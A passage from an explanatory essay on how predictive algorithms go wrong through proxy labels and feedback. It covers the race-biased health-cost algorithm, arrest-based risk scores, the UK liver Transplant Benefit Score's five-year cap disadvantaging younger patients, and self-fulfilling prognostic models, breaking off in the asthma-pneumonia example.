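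| Actual enrolment | 3.3% | 2.9% | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 3.4% | 4.4% | 18.3% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 6.4% | 4.4% | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost | 4.7% | 10.0% | 17.2% |
| Most predicted conditions | 7.6% | 6.7% | 29.2% |

The paper credits doctors with correcting a small part of the algorithm's bias. But its own test found no significant difference between the 19.2% they enrolled and the 18.3% that a random draw at the same scores would have produced (P = 0.83). The doctors also did no better than the random draw in the amount of illness covered.

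More surprisingly, the people choosing patients covered less illness than the flawed label would have. Enrolling the patients with the highest predicted costs would have covered 4.7% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% for the actual enrolment, though with slightly fewer Black patients. The case therefore shows that an algorithm with a better label could have covered more than twice as much illness as the actual enrolment, but not that people choose better than a misaligned algorithm.

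The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. Enrolment depended on administrative conditions that the simulated rules ignored, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. A doctor may also have passed over a very sick patient who was unlikely to benefit. Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most from the programme, but a count of conditions can't confirm this. And because the doctors had the algorithm's help, we can't tell whom they would have chosen without it.

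A more basic problem is that many comparisons between people and algorithms score both against the proxy. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that professionals usually reason about the thing they care about, such as medical need, while models predict whichever label the data contain. If the comparison were scored on cost, a doctor would be marked wrong for picking out a very ill patient with low bills. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on how people and AI make decisions together, and found that only a small fraction examined such problems. When an AI is reported to outperform people, this may be partly because the people were trying to answer a different question.

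### What the developer and regulators did

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed that, at equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process the same but replaced the label with an index combining health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

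The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the algorithm as Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. New York's financial and health regulators had called on UnitedHealth in a letter to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but hospitals were using the scores to decide who needed care.

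The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not add a section on algorithms to its rules against discrimination in health care until May 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The section, titled *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and certain other traits through such tools, and requires reasonable efforts to identify tools that use measures of those traits as inputs. The cost tool took age and sex as inputs but not race, so complying with the second requirement would not have flagged race, the trait that mattered. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* also notes that many tools used in health care fall outside the rule's definition.

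A federal court struck out parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but those parts concerned gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination*. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a change more relevant to cases like this one, a final rule under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. HHS will no longer use disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended them. The cost tool ignored race and predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so its effects were the main evidence against it. It is unclear how far the 2024 rule's section on algorithms can still apply to such a tool.

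HHS has also proposed to drop its requirement for model cards, which show buyers how developers built and tested an AI product. California's attorney general cites the 2019 findings in a statement against the proposal, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration's Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency*. Some states have their own rules. Since July 2024, New York has expected insurers to test AI for unfair discrimination before using it (Newsday, *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*), but that guidance covers underwriting and pricing, not the choice of patients for extra care. Much of the checking therefore falls to hospitals. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders sample clauses for vendor contracts and a checklist to go through before buying a tool.

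### When an extra feature makes the prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model more data can make it worse when the labels are biased. Developers who are stuck with a proxy often add data to compensate, because they assume the model can ignore whatever is useless.

Let Y be the true outcome and Y′ the proxy. A simple model predicts the proxy from a set of features X, and a fuller model also uses a feature Z:

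Ŷ_X = E[Y′ | X] and Ŷ_XZ = E[Y′ | X, Z].

Theorem 1 gives the change in the mean squared error on the true outcome when Z goes into the model:

E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = V − 2C,

where

V = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] and C = E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)].

V is the fall in squared error on the proxy. It is never negative, so adding a feature never looks harmful to a developer who can see only the proxy. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's prediction and the true outcome among cases with the same X. It measures whether the new information moves predictions in the same direction as the true outcome.

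Suppose V is 0.10 and C is 0.03. The error on the proxy falls by 0.10, but the error on the true outcome rises by 0.10 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.04. It rises even though C is positive, which means the feature carries some information about the true outcome.

The fuller model does worse because it adjusts its predictions too much in response to Z. V is also the average squared change that Z makes to the predictions, and C divided by V is the average change in the true value per unit change in the prediction. Here it is 0.3. When Z raises the fuller model's prediction by one unit, the true value rises by only 0.3 on average, so the model overshoots by 0.7. The simple model doesn't use Z, so its prediction falls short by 0.3. Adding Z reduces the true error only if the true value changes by more than half as much as the prediction.

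Some of this overreaction can be harmless. If the proxy were always exactly three times the true outcome, adding any informative feature would raise the squared error on the truth but rank the cases better, and a hospital with 100 places to fill needs only the ranking. The damage is harder to repair when the feature moves predictions in the wrong direction, and the paper has a simpler test for that. Suppose Z is a single feature and the fuller model's prediction changes linearly with it. Leaving Z out gives a lower true error if, among cases with the same X, Z's average covariance with the truth is zero or has the opposite sign from its average covariance with the proxy.

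The usual advice to include everything is sound when the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise, such as a clerk's random typing errors. Then C equals V, and the true error falls by the same amount as the proxy error. With label bias, the two may no longer fall together, so a developer has to ask why the labels are wrong as well as how often.

### Arrests and neighbourhoods

Courts in the United States often use risk scores to help decide whether to detain someone before trial. The goal is public safety, but the data record arrests and convictions rather than crimes, so developers train the scores to predict rearrest. An arrest depends on what a person did and on how many police were there to notice it.

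Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. Suppose also that where people live has little influence on whether they commit crimes. The person from the heavily policed neighbourhood probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record, because police there catch a larger share of them. If past offending predicts future offending, that person is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again because the police are still there. A model trained on arrests learns that a heavily policed address means higher risk, so it correctly predicts who is more likely to be arrested but gives the higher risk score to the person less likely to commit a crime.

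Zanger-Tishler and colleagues build this into a small statistical model in which every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Policing raises arrests with strength α, criminal behaviour raises arrests with strength γ, and δ measures how far behaviour persists over time. A preprint of the paper, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), derives the covariances. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, then among people with the same arrest record, the covariance between policing and future crime is

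−αγδ.

With all three strengths at 0.4, this comes to −0.064, while the covariance between policing and future arrests is about +0.31. By Theorem 1, adding neighbourhood to the model therefore lowers its squared error on arrests by about 0.11 but raises it on crime by about 0.16.

The result changes if neighbourhood does affect behaviour. Let β be the strength of that effect. With the other values unchanged, the covariance between policing and future crime becomes positive once β passes about 0.09, but the model without neighbourhood still predicts crime with lower squared error until β reaches about 0.38.

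The paper then uses data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The rearrests are real, but nobody knows which people went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions. They compared a model that used age, number of past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district with a model that left out the district. The model without the district had a higher AUC on the simulated crimes if people from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, while the model with the district did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

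Real arrest data therefore cannot show which model is better at predicting crime. Some outside evidence indicates that policing distorts the records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of drug dealing in Seattle and another that compared speeding tickets with mobile phone movements. Both found that enforcement varied between places by more than the offences did. But the choice of model also depends on how much neighbourhood affects crime, which neither study measured.

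### Fewer predictors, more patients in need

The health-cost data released by Obermeyer and colleagues include later health as well as later spending, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check whether a better prediction of cost was a worse guide to health. The released records are synthetic, to protect patients, but their statistical relationships approximate the real ones. The researchers trained two models to predict future cost, one using all 150 available predictors and the other using only the 128 that described current health, which left out past spending and demographic details.

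They then counted how many of each model's highest-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The model with 128 predictors still used the flawed label, but it found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients at every programme size they tried.

Past spending predicts future bills in much the same way that neighbourhood predicts arrests. Of two patients with the same diagnoses, the one with higher past bills has probably had easier access to care. That patient is likely to have higher bills next year too, without necessarily being sicker. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a similar pattern in a stroke model, where colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict strokes. These have little to do with strokes, but they are common in the records of people who see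 doctors often.

The re-analysis removed 22 predictors together, so it does not show which of them caused the harm. It also used only one data set, with a label that researchers already knew was biased. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest being especially careful with features that are not directly related to the true outcome, since these offer little benefit and have a real chance of making things worse.

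### Choosing a better label

Measuring the true goal fixes a bad label, whereas dropping features only limits the damage. For the cost tool this was fairly easy, because hospitals already held records of patients' health. Where the true goal is expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring it for a sample of people. A hospital might give a few hundred randomly chosen patients a thorough examination. That would be too few to train a large model but could be enough to test whether a cost model that uses past spending ranks those patients better or worse than one that doesn't. The sample has to include people who rarely see a doctor, or it will have the same gaps as the billing data.

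For crime, even a sample of true outcomes may be impossible to get, since offenders have good reason not to report what the police missed. The remaining option is to simulate the true outcome, as in the study of felony arrests, and check whether the choice of features holds under all plausible assumptions. If it does, the developer can use those features without knowing the true outcome. If not, the choice depends on a contestable theory about crime and policing, and the people who use the score should know that.

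Guerdan and colleagues note that a decision can affect the proxy label and the real goal differently. For example, a treatment programme may improve patients' health while raising their medical costs. If cost is the proxy, later data would make the programme's successes look like failures. The records also show only what happened under the option someone chose, not what would have happened under the alternative.

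*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method meant to detect bad labels before anyone trains a full model. It trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimates how many records the network needs to learn each group well. If the network needs very different numbers of records for Black and white patients labeled "high risk", the label probably applies to different kinds of patients in the two groups.

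They tried the method on the health-cost data with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total. When total cost defined high risk, the gap between Black and white patients was 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When active chronic conditions defined it, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This matches the finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that the chronic-conditions label was less biased. Among low-risk patients, gaps remained with all three labels, though chronic conditions again gave the smallest.

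This screening test is useful, but here it had the advantage of being applied to a case whose answer was known. It can only be used to choose among labels that someone has already recorded, and Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't identify the cause of a bias. Because the test compares groups, a label that is equally wrong for everyone could also pass. Examples might include a label that covers only the first five years of a transplant patient's survival, or one that describes what is in a picture when the real question is whether the picture breaks a rule.

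*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) gives reviewers ten questions instead of a statistic. These include whether the proxy follows the true goal in every population where the model will be used, whether it might reflect access to care, and whether a negative label could mean that nobody did the test. The last question also applies to the count of chronic conditions, because a patient whom no doctor has tested for diabetes appears in the records as not having it. If doctors test Black patients less often, the true gap in illness at equal scores was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions to 3.8. The laboratory results partly address this problem, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

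Training a model on a new label can also correct an established human standard. Adebamowo and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to predict patients' pain from X-rays of their knees. Its severity measure captured substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than the grades radiologists normally use. The model's measure was a better proxy for what patients felt because its designers had trained it on the patients' own reports.

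When no better label is available, Adebamowo and colleagues recommend claiming only what the data can support. A developer could still sell a model like Impact Pro as a forecast of next year's bills, which is useful for budgeting. To market it as a measure of medical need, the developer would first have to show that it ranks patients by need, separately for each group of patients it will be used on.

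## How did a liver-matching algorithm put younger patients at a disadvantage?

Even a label that measures something patients care about can mislead if it covers too short a period. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, matches many donated livers to patients by predicting how much longer each patient would live with a transplant than without one. The prediction covers only the next five years, so it leaves out most of the extra years a young patient could gain.

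### From regional lists to a national score

Until March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) offered each liver first to the transplant centre whose zone it came from, and doctors there chose among their own patients. They matched blood group and size, then looked for the sickest patient, according to a presentation NHSBT prepared before the change. The sickest patients were those with high scores on UKELD, a short formula that uses the blood levels of a few markers, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* A patient's chances therefore depended partly on where donors died, and someone much sicker in another zone could miss out.

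The replacement, the Transplant Benefit Score, ranks patients on a national list each time a liver becomes available. It uses 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. One statistical model, M1, predicts the patient's survival on the waiting list without a transplant, and another, M2, predicts survival after receiving that particular liver. Each model produces a survival curve S(t), the probability of still being alive at time t. The score is the area between the two curves over five years:

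TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_M2(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_M1(t) dt.

The area under a survival curve up to year five is the average time a patient lives within those five years, so the score is a number of days or years gained. NHSBT offers the liver to the patient with the highest score, then to the next if the first offer fails.

Narayanan and colleagues instead describe the calculation as comparing each patient's chances of surviving five years, which would be a cruder score. Suppose that without a transplant, one patient would die next month and another in four years. Neither would survive five years on the list, so the cruder score would treat their need as equal. Under NHSBT's definition, the first patient's need is greater by almost four years.

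In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the algorithm's designers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, simulated three ways of ranking patients: by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the two combined. They compared deaths on the waiting list and patients' years of life under each, and chose the combined score.

### What the five-year limit does

Suppose doctors knew exactly how long two patients would live.

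| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 34.5 | 12.5 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 30 | 10 |
| Gain within five years | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The younger patient gains three times as much life but gets a fifth of the older patient's score. The forecasts in this example are perfect, so the problem is entirely in the target. Extending the limit to ten years wouldn't fix it, because the younger patient's gain would count as 5.5 years and the older patient's as 7.5. The younger patient would come first only if the limit were longer than 14.5 years.

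The older patient might still be the right person to receive the first liver. If another liver is sure to arrive in the fourth year, the younger patient can wait for it and both will live. The score doesn't account for this, with or without a cap, because it values each transplant separately. And the younger patient can wait safely only if another liver comes, which becomes less likely if older patients with higher scores keep joining the list.

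In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told the designers through official channels that the cap "diminishes the benefits for younger patients" and ignored the greater number of years lost when a young person dies. Narayanan and colleagues quote this warning and the designers' explanation that they chose five years because data for that period were readily available and longer follow-up was not. The lack of longer follow-up was a real obstacle to measuring later survival, but those years still had value. The designers could have extrapolated the survival curves or adjusted the ranking openly for age.

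The five-year cap also made the model of survival after a transplant nearly redundant. About 85% of patients live at least five years after a transplant, so predicted survival within that period is about four and a half years for most groups. The score subtracts predicted survival on the waiting list from this nearly constant number, so it ranks patients mostly by need, although the main argument for it had been that it would also account for benefit.

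### How large is the gap between old and young?

Attia and colleagues measured the effect in a 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They used the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and a UKELD of at least 49, the usual minimum for joining the UK list. They combined the records with representative synthetic data to model the scores, then compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over.

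| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD (severity of disease) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, within five years | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients' score was almost twice as high, although the two groups were equally ill by UKELD and by two versions of MELD, the severity score used in the United States and several European countries. Almost the whole gap comes from the waiting-list model, since the two groups' predicted survival differs by about 600 days without a transplant but only 26 days with one. The cap also contributes, because it leaves out the many extra years that younger people can expect after year five.

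The waiting-list model could be right to predict a higher risk for older patients with the same severity score, since an older body may cope less well with the same disease. NHSBT's figures for 1,194 patients on the list in 2018–19 suggest this. About 7% of those aged 60 or over died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with about 3% of those under 50, even though the older group received more than its share of livers. But a prediction of 861 days' survival for a typical younger patient is based on little data. Most people receive a transplant, die or deteriorate and leave the list within two years, so few deaths are recorded after that point. Attia and colleagues caution that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predicted benefits inaccurate.

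Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The later study supports a weaker claim. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means highly urgent disease, to reach a score likely to bring an offer. Some older patients could reach that score with a UKELD below the minimum of 49. The study modelled scores for one unit's patients and did not track actual offers.

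### Cancer patients and the 2022 correction

The scheme also put patients with liver cancer at a disadvantage, mainly because of its predictions rather than the cap. The waiting-list model predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. The designers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, using different sets of records. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. A doctor would have found the result absurd, but it was hard to spot in the models' coefficients. For most of the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely got a liver through the score.

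*National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper that an NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) statistician wrote for the service's liver advisers in November 2021, shows how sensitive the ranking was to modelling choices. The statisticians simulated the allocation of about 556 livers using different groups of past patients and different baseline years, the reference point from which the waiting-list model starts. Cancer patients came first for between 13 and 131 livers, depending on these choices. The working group recommended replacing the estimated baselines with curves drawn from published studies because there was so little data beyond two years. NHSBT updated the score in October 2022.

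The recommended version put cancer patients, who made up 21% of the list, first for 15% of livers, up from 5% in a simulation of the existing score. Because cancer patients tend to be older, this correction made things worse for younger patients.

| Age | Share of the waiting list | Share of actual transplants, 2018–19 | Share under the recommended score, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 33% | 29% | 24% |
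| 50–59 | 34% | 33% | 30% |
| 60 or over | 33% | 38% | 45% |

Some of the difference between the last two columns may be because surgeons decline offers in practice. The working group noted the shift towards older patients and accepted it as a consequence of fairer access for people with cancer.

In the same simulations, the recommended version produced about 3,890 life-years, compared with about 4,090 for the existing score, and the number of deaths was almost the same. The group had ruled out several versions that produced more life-years because they gave cancer patients too few livers. So although NHSBT presents the score as a way to gain life-years, its advisers were willing to give up about 5% of them to treat one group more fairly. They could have made a similar adjustment for age.

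### Fewer deaths on the list

The scheme's defenders have good evidence that it helped. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years. Patients survived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after transplant did not worsen. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations that want the scheme changed, also credits it with reducing deaths.

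The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the change, 10% to 11% of adults without the most urgent status died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, so at least one period was no better than before. The pandemic and changes in the supply of livers could explain some of that variation.

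NHSBT began offering livers nationally and ranking patients by the new score on the same day, so comparing outcomes before and after can't separate the effects of the two changes. Sending livers to the sickest people anywhere in the country might have saved many lives even with the old formula. The figures also cover only the first one or two years after listing, or the first year after a transplant, so we can't use them to judge whether the scheme gains more life over patients' lifetimes than the doctors' choices did.

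Clinicians have also defended how the score handles cancer. Attia and colleagues criticised the score in a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, and a reader's comment below the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of the replies. Raj and colleagues answered that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Ranking some of them lower may therefore be sensible. Qu and Schmelzle replied that MELD, the alternative the critics prefer, also has problems with cancer patients.

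The score also selected the patient in only about 2,400 of the roughly 6,600 liver transplants from deceased donors during the scheme's first seven and a half years. The most urgent patients come first under separate rules. Centres still choose who receives livers from donors declared dead after their hearts stopped, rather than after brain death. This discretion has been a lifeline for some younger patients, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement by a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC). Doctors typically diagnose this bile duct disease in people's twenties or thirties.

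### Should life-years decide?

Removing the cap would correct the score only if the goal is to gain as many years of life as possible. NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims, which are to gain more life-years from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. These aims can conflict. In the example above, the younger patient has priority under the first aim, by 30 years to 10, but the older patient has priority under the second because they will die sooner without a liver. Better survival data can't determine how much weight to give each aim.

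The old rule of treating the sickest first was also an ethical choice. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a German survey of medical staff, patients and students, treats urgency and capacity to benefit as competing principles, because the sickest patients often do worse after surgery. Narayanan and colleagues object that automation tends to favour whatever is easy to calculate, such as years of life, and argue that the public should debate the choice before it is automated. They accept that having to state the criteria precisely can improve that debate.

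One argument for favouring younger patients is that they have more years to gain. The patient group added in its 2015 warning that they have not yet had the chance to live their lives, which would count in their favour even if an older patient stood to gain as many years. An older patient might reply that ten more years matter as much to her as to anyone, and that a lifetime score would move her down the list because of her age, as the present score does to younger patients.

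Trivedi reported another complaint from patients, about who deserves a liver. Younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it in childhood, while older people more often developed it through habits such as drinking. But alcohol-related disease was the recorded diagnosis for only 27% of the patients in NHSBT's 2018–19 data, so favouring younger patients for this reason would also penalise many older people with other diseases. British policy has tended to judge drinkers by their prognosis. British Liver Trust's *Liver transplantation for severe alcohol-related hepatitis* describes how a working group decided to consider transplants for carefully selected patients with that condition, because doctors could identify those most likely to die without one.

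The score also leaves out quality of life. One patient in the joint statement described an itch so constant that sleep was almost impossible. People with such conditions wait on a separate list, which receives a random 10% of the livers that reach the non-urgent stage. Adjusting the score for quality of life might help them, but Narayanan and colleagues warn that such adjustments can lower the priority of disabled people.

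### The 2025 review

NHSBT reviewed the scheme in 2025. The seven patient organisations asked it to consider years of life beyond the cap, reconsider the weight given to age, and include quality of life. They also wanted independent experts to check the calculation and NHSBT to explain it openly.

The draft recommendations that NHSBT presented in September went beyond a longer time limit. According to PSC Support's reply to the draft, they included a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life and extra points for patients with certain diagnoses. Patients and doctors could calculate the scores themselves, and age would no longer enter as an "unadjusted variable". Among equally ill patients, being older raises the predicted five-year gain but probably lowers the lifetime gain. Under the test that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proposed for biased labels, a model may do better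 without a feature that has opposite effects like these. A score based on need would still not maximise life-years, but what it measures would be clearer.

The review also recommended a process for appealing a patient's place in the ranking. The UK has had a National Appeals Panel since 2011, but it decides only whether people who don't meet the standard criteria may join the list. Approval brings no automatic priority, according to *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Sarah Meredith, the 31-year-old patient at the centre of the *Financial Times* investigation, found that her doctors could not override the score and she could not appeal against it. When she asked for an explanation, the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

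In his *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2024 study on age. Manas gave no date for a new score, and PSC Support had complained that earlier changes to the scheme had still not been made more than five years after advisers agreed on them.

NHSBT has since directly changed priority by age for hearts. Children had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and waited five times as long. On December 2, 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHSBT announced that children would have much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

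## How can acting on a correct forecast make outcomes worse?

The Transplant Benefit Score compares two forecasts, of survival with and without a new liver. Many medical models make only one forecast, of what will happen to patients under the care they usually get. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how much it would change the outcome, which even an accurate single forecast doesn't provide. The labels for such a model can be perfect, since the records correctly show who lived and who died, but the model is still misaligned because its objective is to forecast the outcome, while the doctor's goal is to improve it.

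Sometimes one forecast is enough to make a decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) borrows the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She knows what an umbrella does, and carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so she only needs the chance of rain. The threshold rule for pneumonia similarly assumed that treatment helps the sick and does a known amount of harm to the healthy. One forecast isn't enough when a drug helps some patients much more than others, because the decision also depends on how much each patient would benefit.

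Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, contrast two ways of choosing whom to treat. One uses baseline risk, which is a forecast of Y(0). The other uses the expected improvement,

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X],

where X is what the doctor knows about the patient. The improvement is much harder to learn, because nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person.

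### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Experts advise it to treat fewer people because of the side effects. The centre decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, on the assumption that the side effects are worth it for them. Its researchers use past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

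As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two groups are the same size. Radiotherapy has no effect on slow tumours, but it raises survival for patients with fast ones from 20% to 40%.

| Policy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survival overall | AUC of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours (the better forecast) | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |
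| Treat only fast tumours | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |

The preprint *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives the AUC of a model that sorts patients into two groups as the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow tumours, and specificity is the share of deaths that were among patients with fast tumours. When the centre treats everyone, both are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, with 100 patients in each group, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours (75%) and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast ones (67%), so the AUC rises to about 0.71.

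The forecast ranked the groups correctly from the start, and acting on it widened the gap between them. The old policy of treating everyone gave better six-month survival, even though it used no forecast. The centre could also have treated only patients with fast tumours, which would have halved the number treated without losing any lives.

### What monitoring would miss

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse when treatment is based on the model than it was under the old policy. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. Their theorem covers a simple setting in which the mix of patients stays the same and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now decides whom to treat using a single yes-or-no feature.

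Suppose the hospital now treats only the patients with the better survival forecast. If the treatment doesn't make survival worse in either group, the model will be self-fulfilling, as long as neither group's outcome is certain in advance. The model is also harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and the patients who now go untreated would have benefited from treatment. Neither condition depends on how well the model predicted past outcomes, so a model with a good validation score can still cause this harm.

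The policy changes only one group's treatment, so a change in AUC can show whether the policy helped, but only if we know how the hospital treated patients before.

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best forecast | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best forecast | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the worst forecast | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
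| Patients with the worst forecast | No one | Harm | Benefit |

A useful model can therefore appear to be failing. Suppose two equal groups have a 30% and a 10% risk of a heart attack, and a hospital uses the model to give the first group a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 20% of patients to 12.5%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. Someone monitoring only the AUC might withdraw the model. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that models could be harmful and self-fulfilling even when the treatment was beneficial on average and had no extreme effects. The AUC of some of these harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

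Calibration reveals more, because the radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for fast tumours but only 20% of those patients survive after the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated only if, for each group, the treatment stays the same or changing it doesn't affect the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome the model predicts. If the centre treated only fast tumours, survival would still match the forecast, and half the patients would avoid the side effects of radiotherapy.

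Retraining the model on newer data, the usual response to lost calibration, would make matters worse here. The retrained model would give patients with fast tumours a 20% chance of survival, which is correct under the new policy, and the centre would have even more reason to withhold radiotherapy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure in that group. These patients' survival may then fall further. Later improvements might make ECMO worth offering to them, but the hospital would have no new treated cases to learn from.

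Doctors' own forecasts can fulfil themselves too. When doctors judge treatment futile and withdraw it, the patient's death seems to confirm the judgment, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also counts as self-fulfilling cases where the patient would have died anyway and the forecast affected only how. Such cases also prevent doctors from learning, because the records look the same whether or not treatment could have saved the patient. A partial remedy is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

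A system that chooses its announcements to maximise accuracy can end up choosing harmful ones. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes models that take the announced prediction as an input and estimate the outcome that would follow. The same model can serve different goals, depending on how the announcement is chosen. Suppose the cancer centre treats all patients for whom the system announces survival and no others. For fast tumours, announcing death is right 80% of the time, because those patients go untreated, while announcing survival is right only 40% of the time. A system that maximises the share of correct announcements would announce death for fast tumours and survival for slow ones. It would be right in 70% of cases, and 40% of patients would survive. A system that maximises survival could announce survival for everyone, which would be right in only 50% of cases, but 50% of patients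 would survive.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real example from the mid-1990s, a project that used ordinary hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

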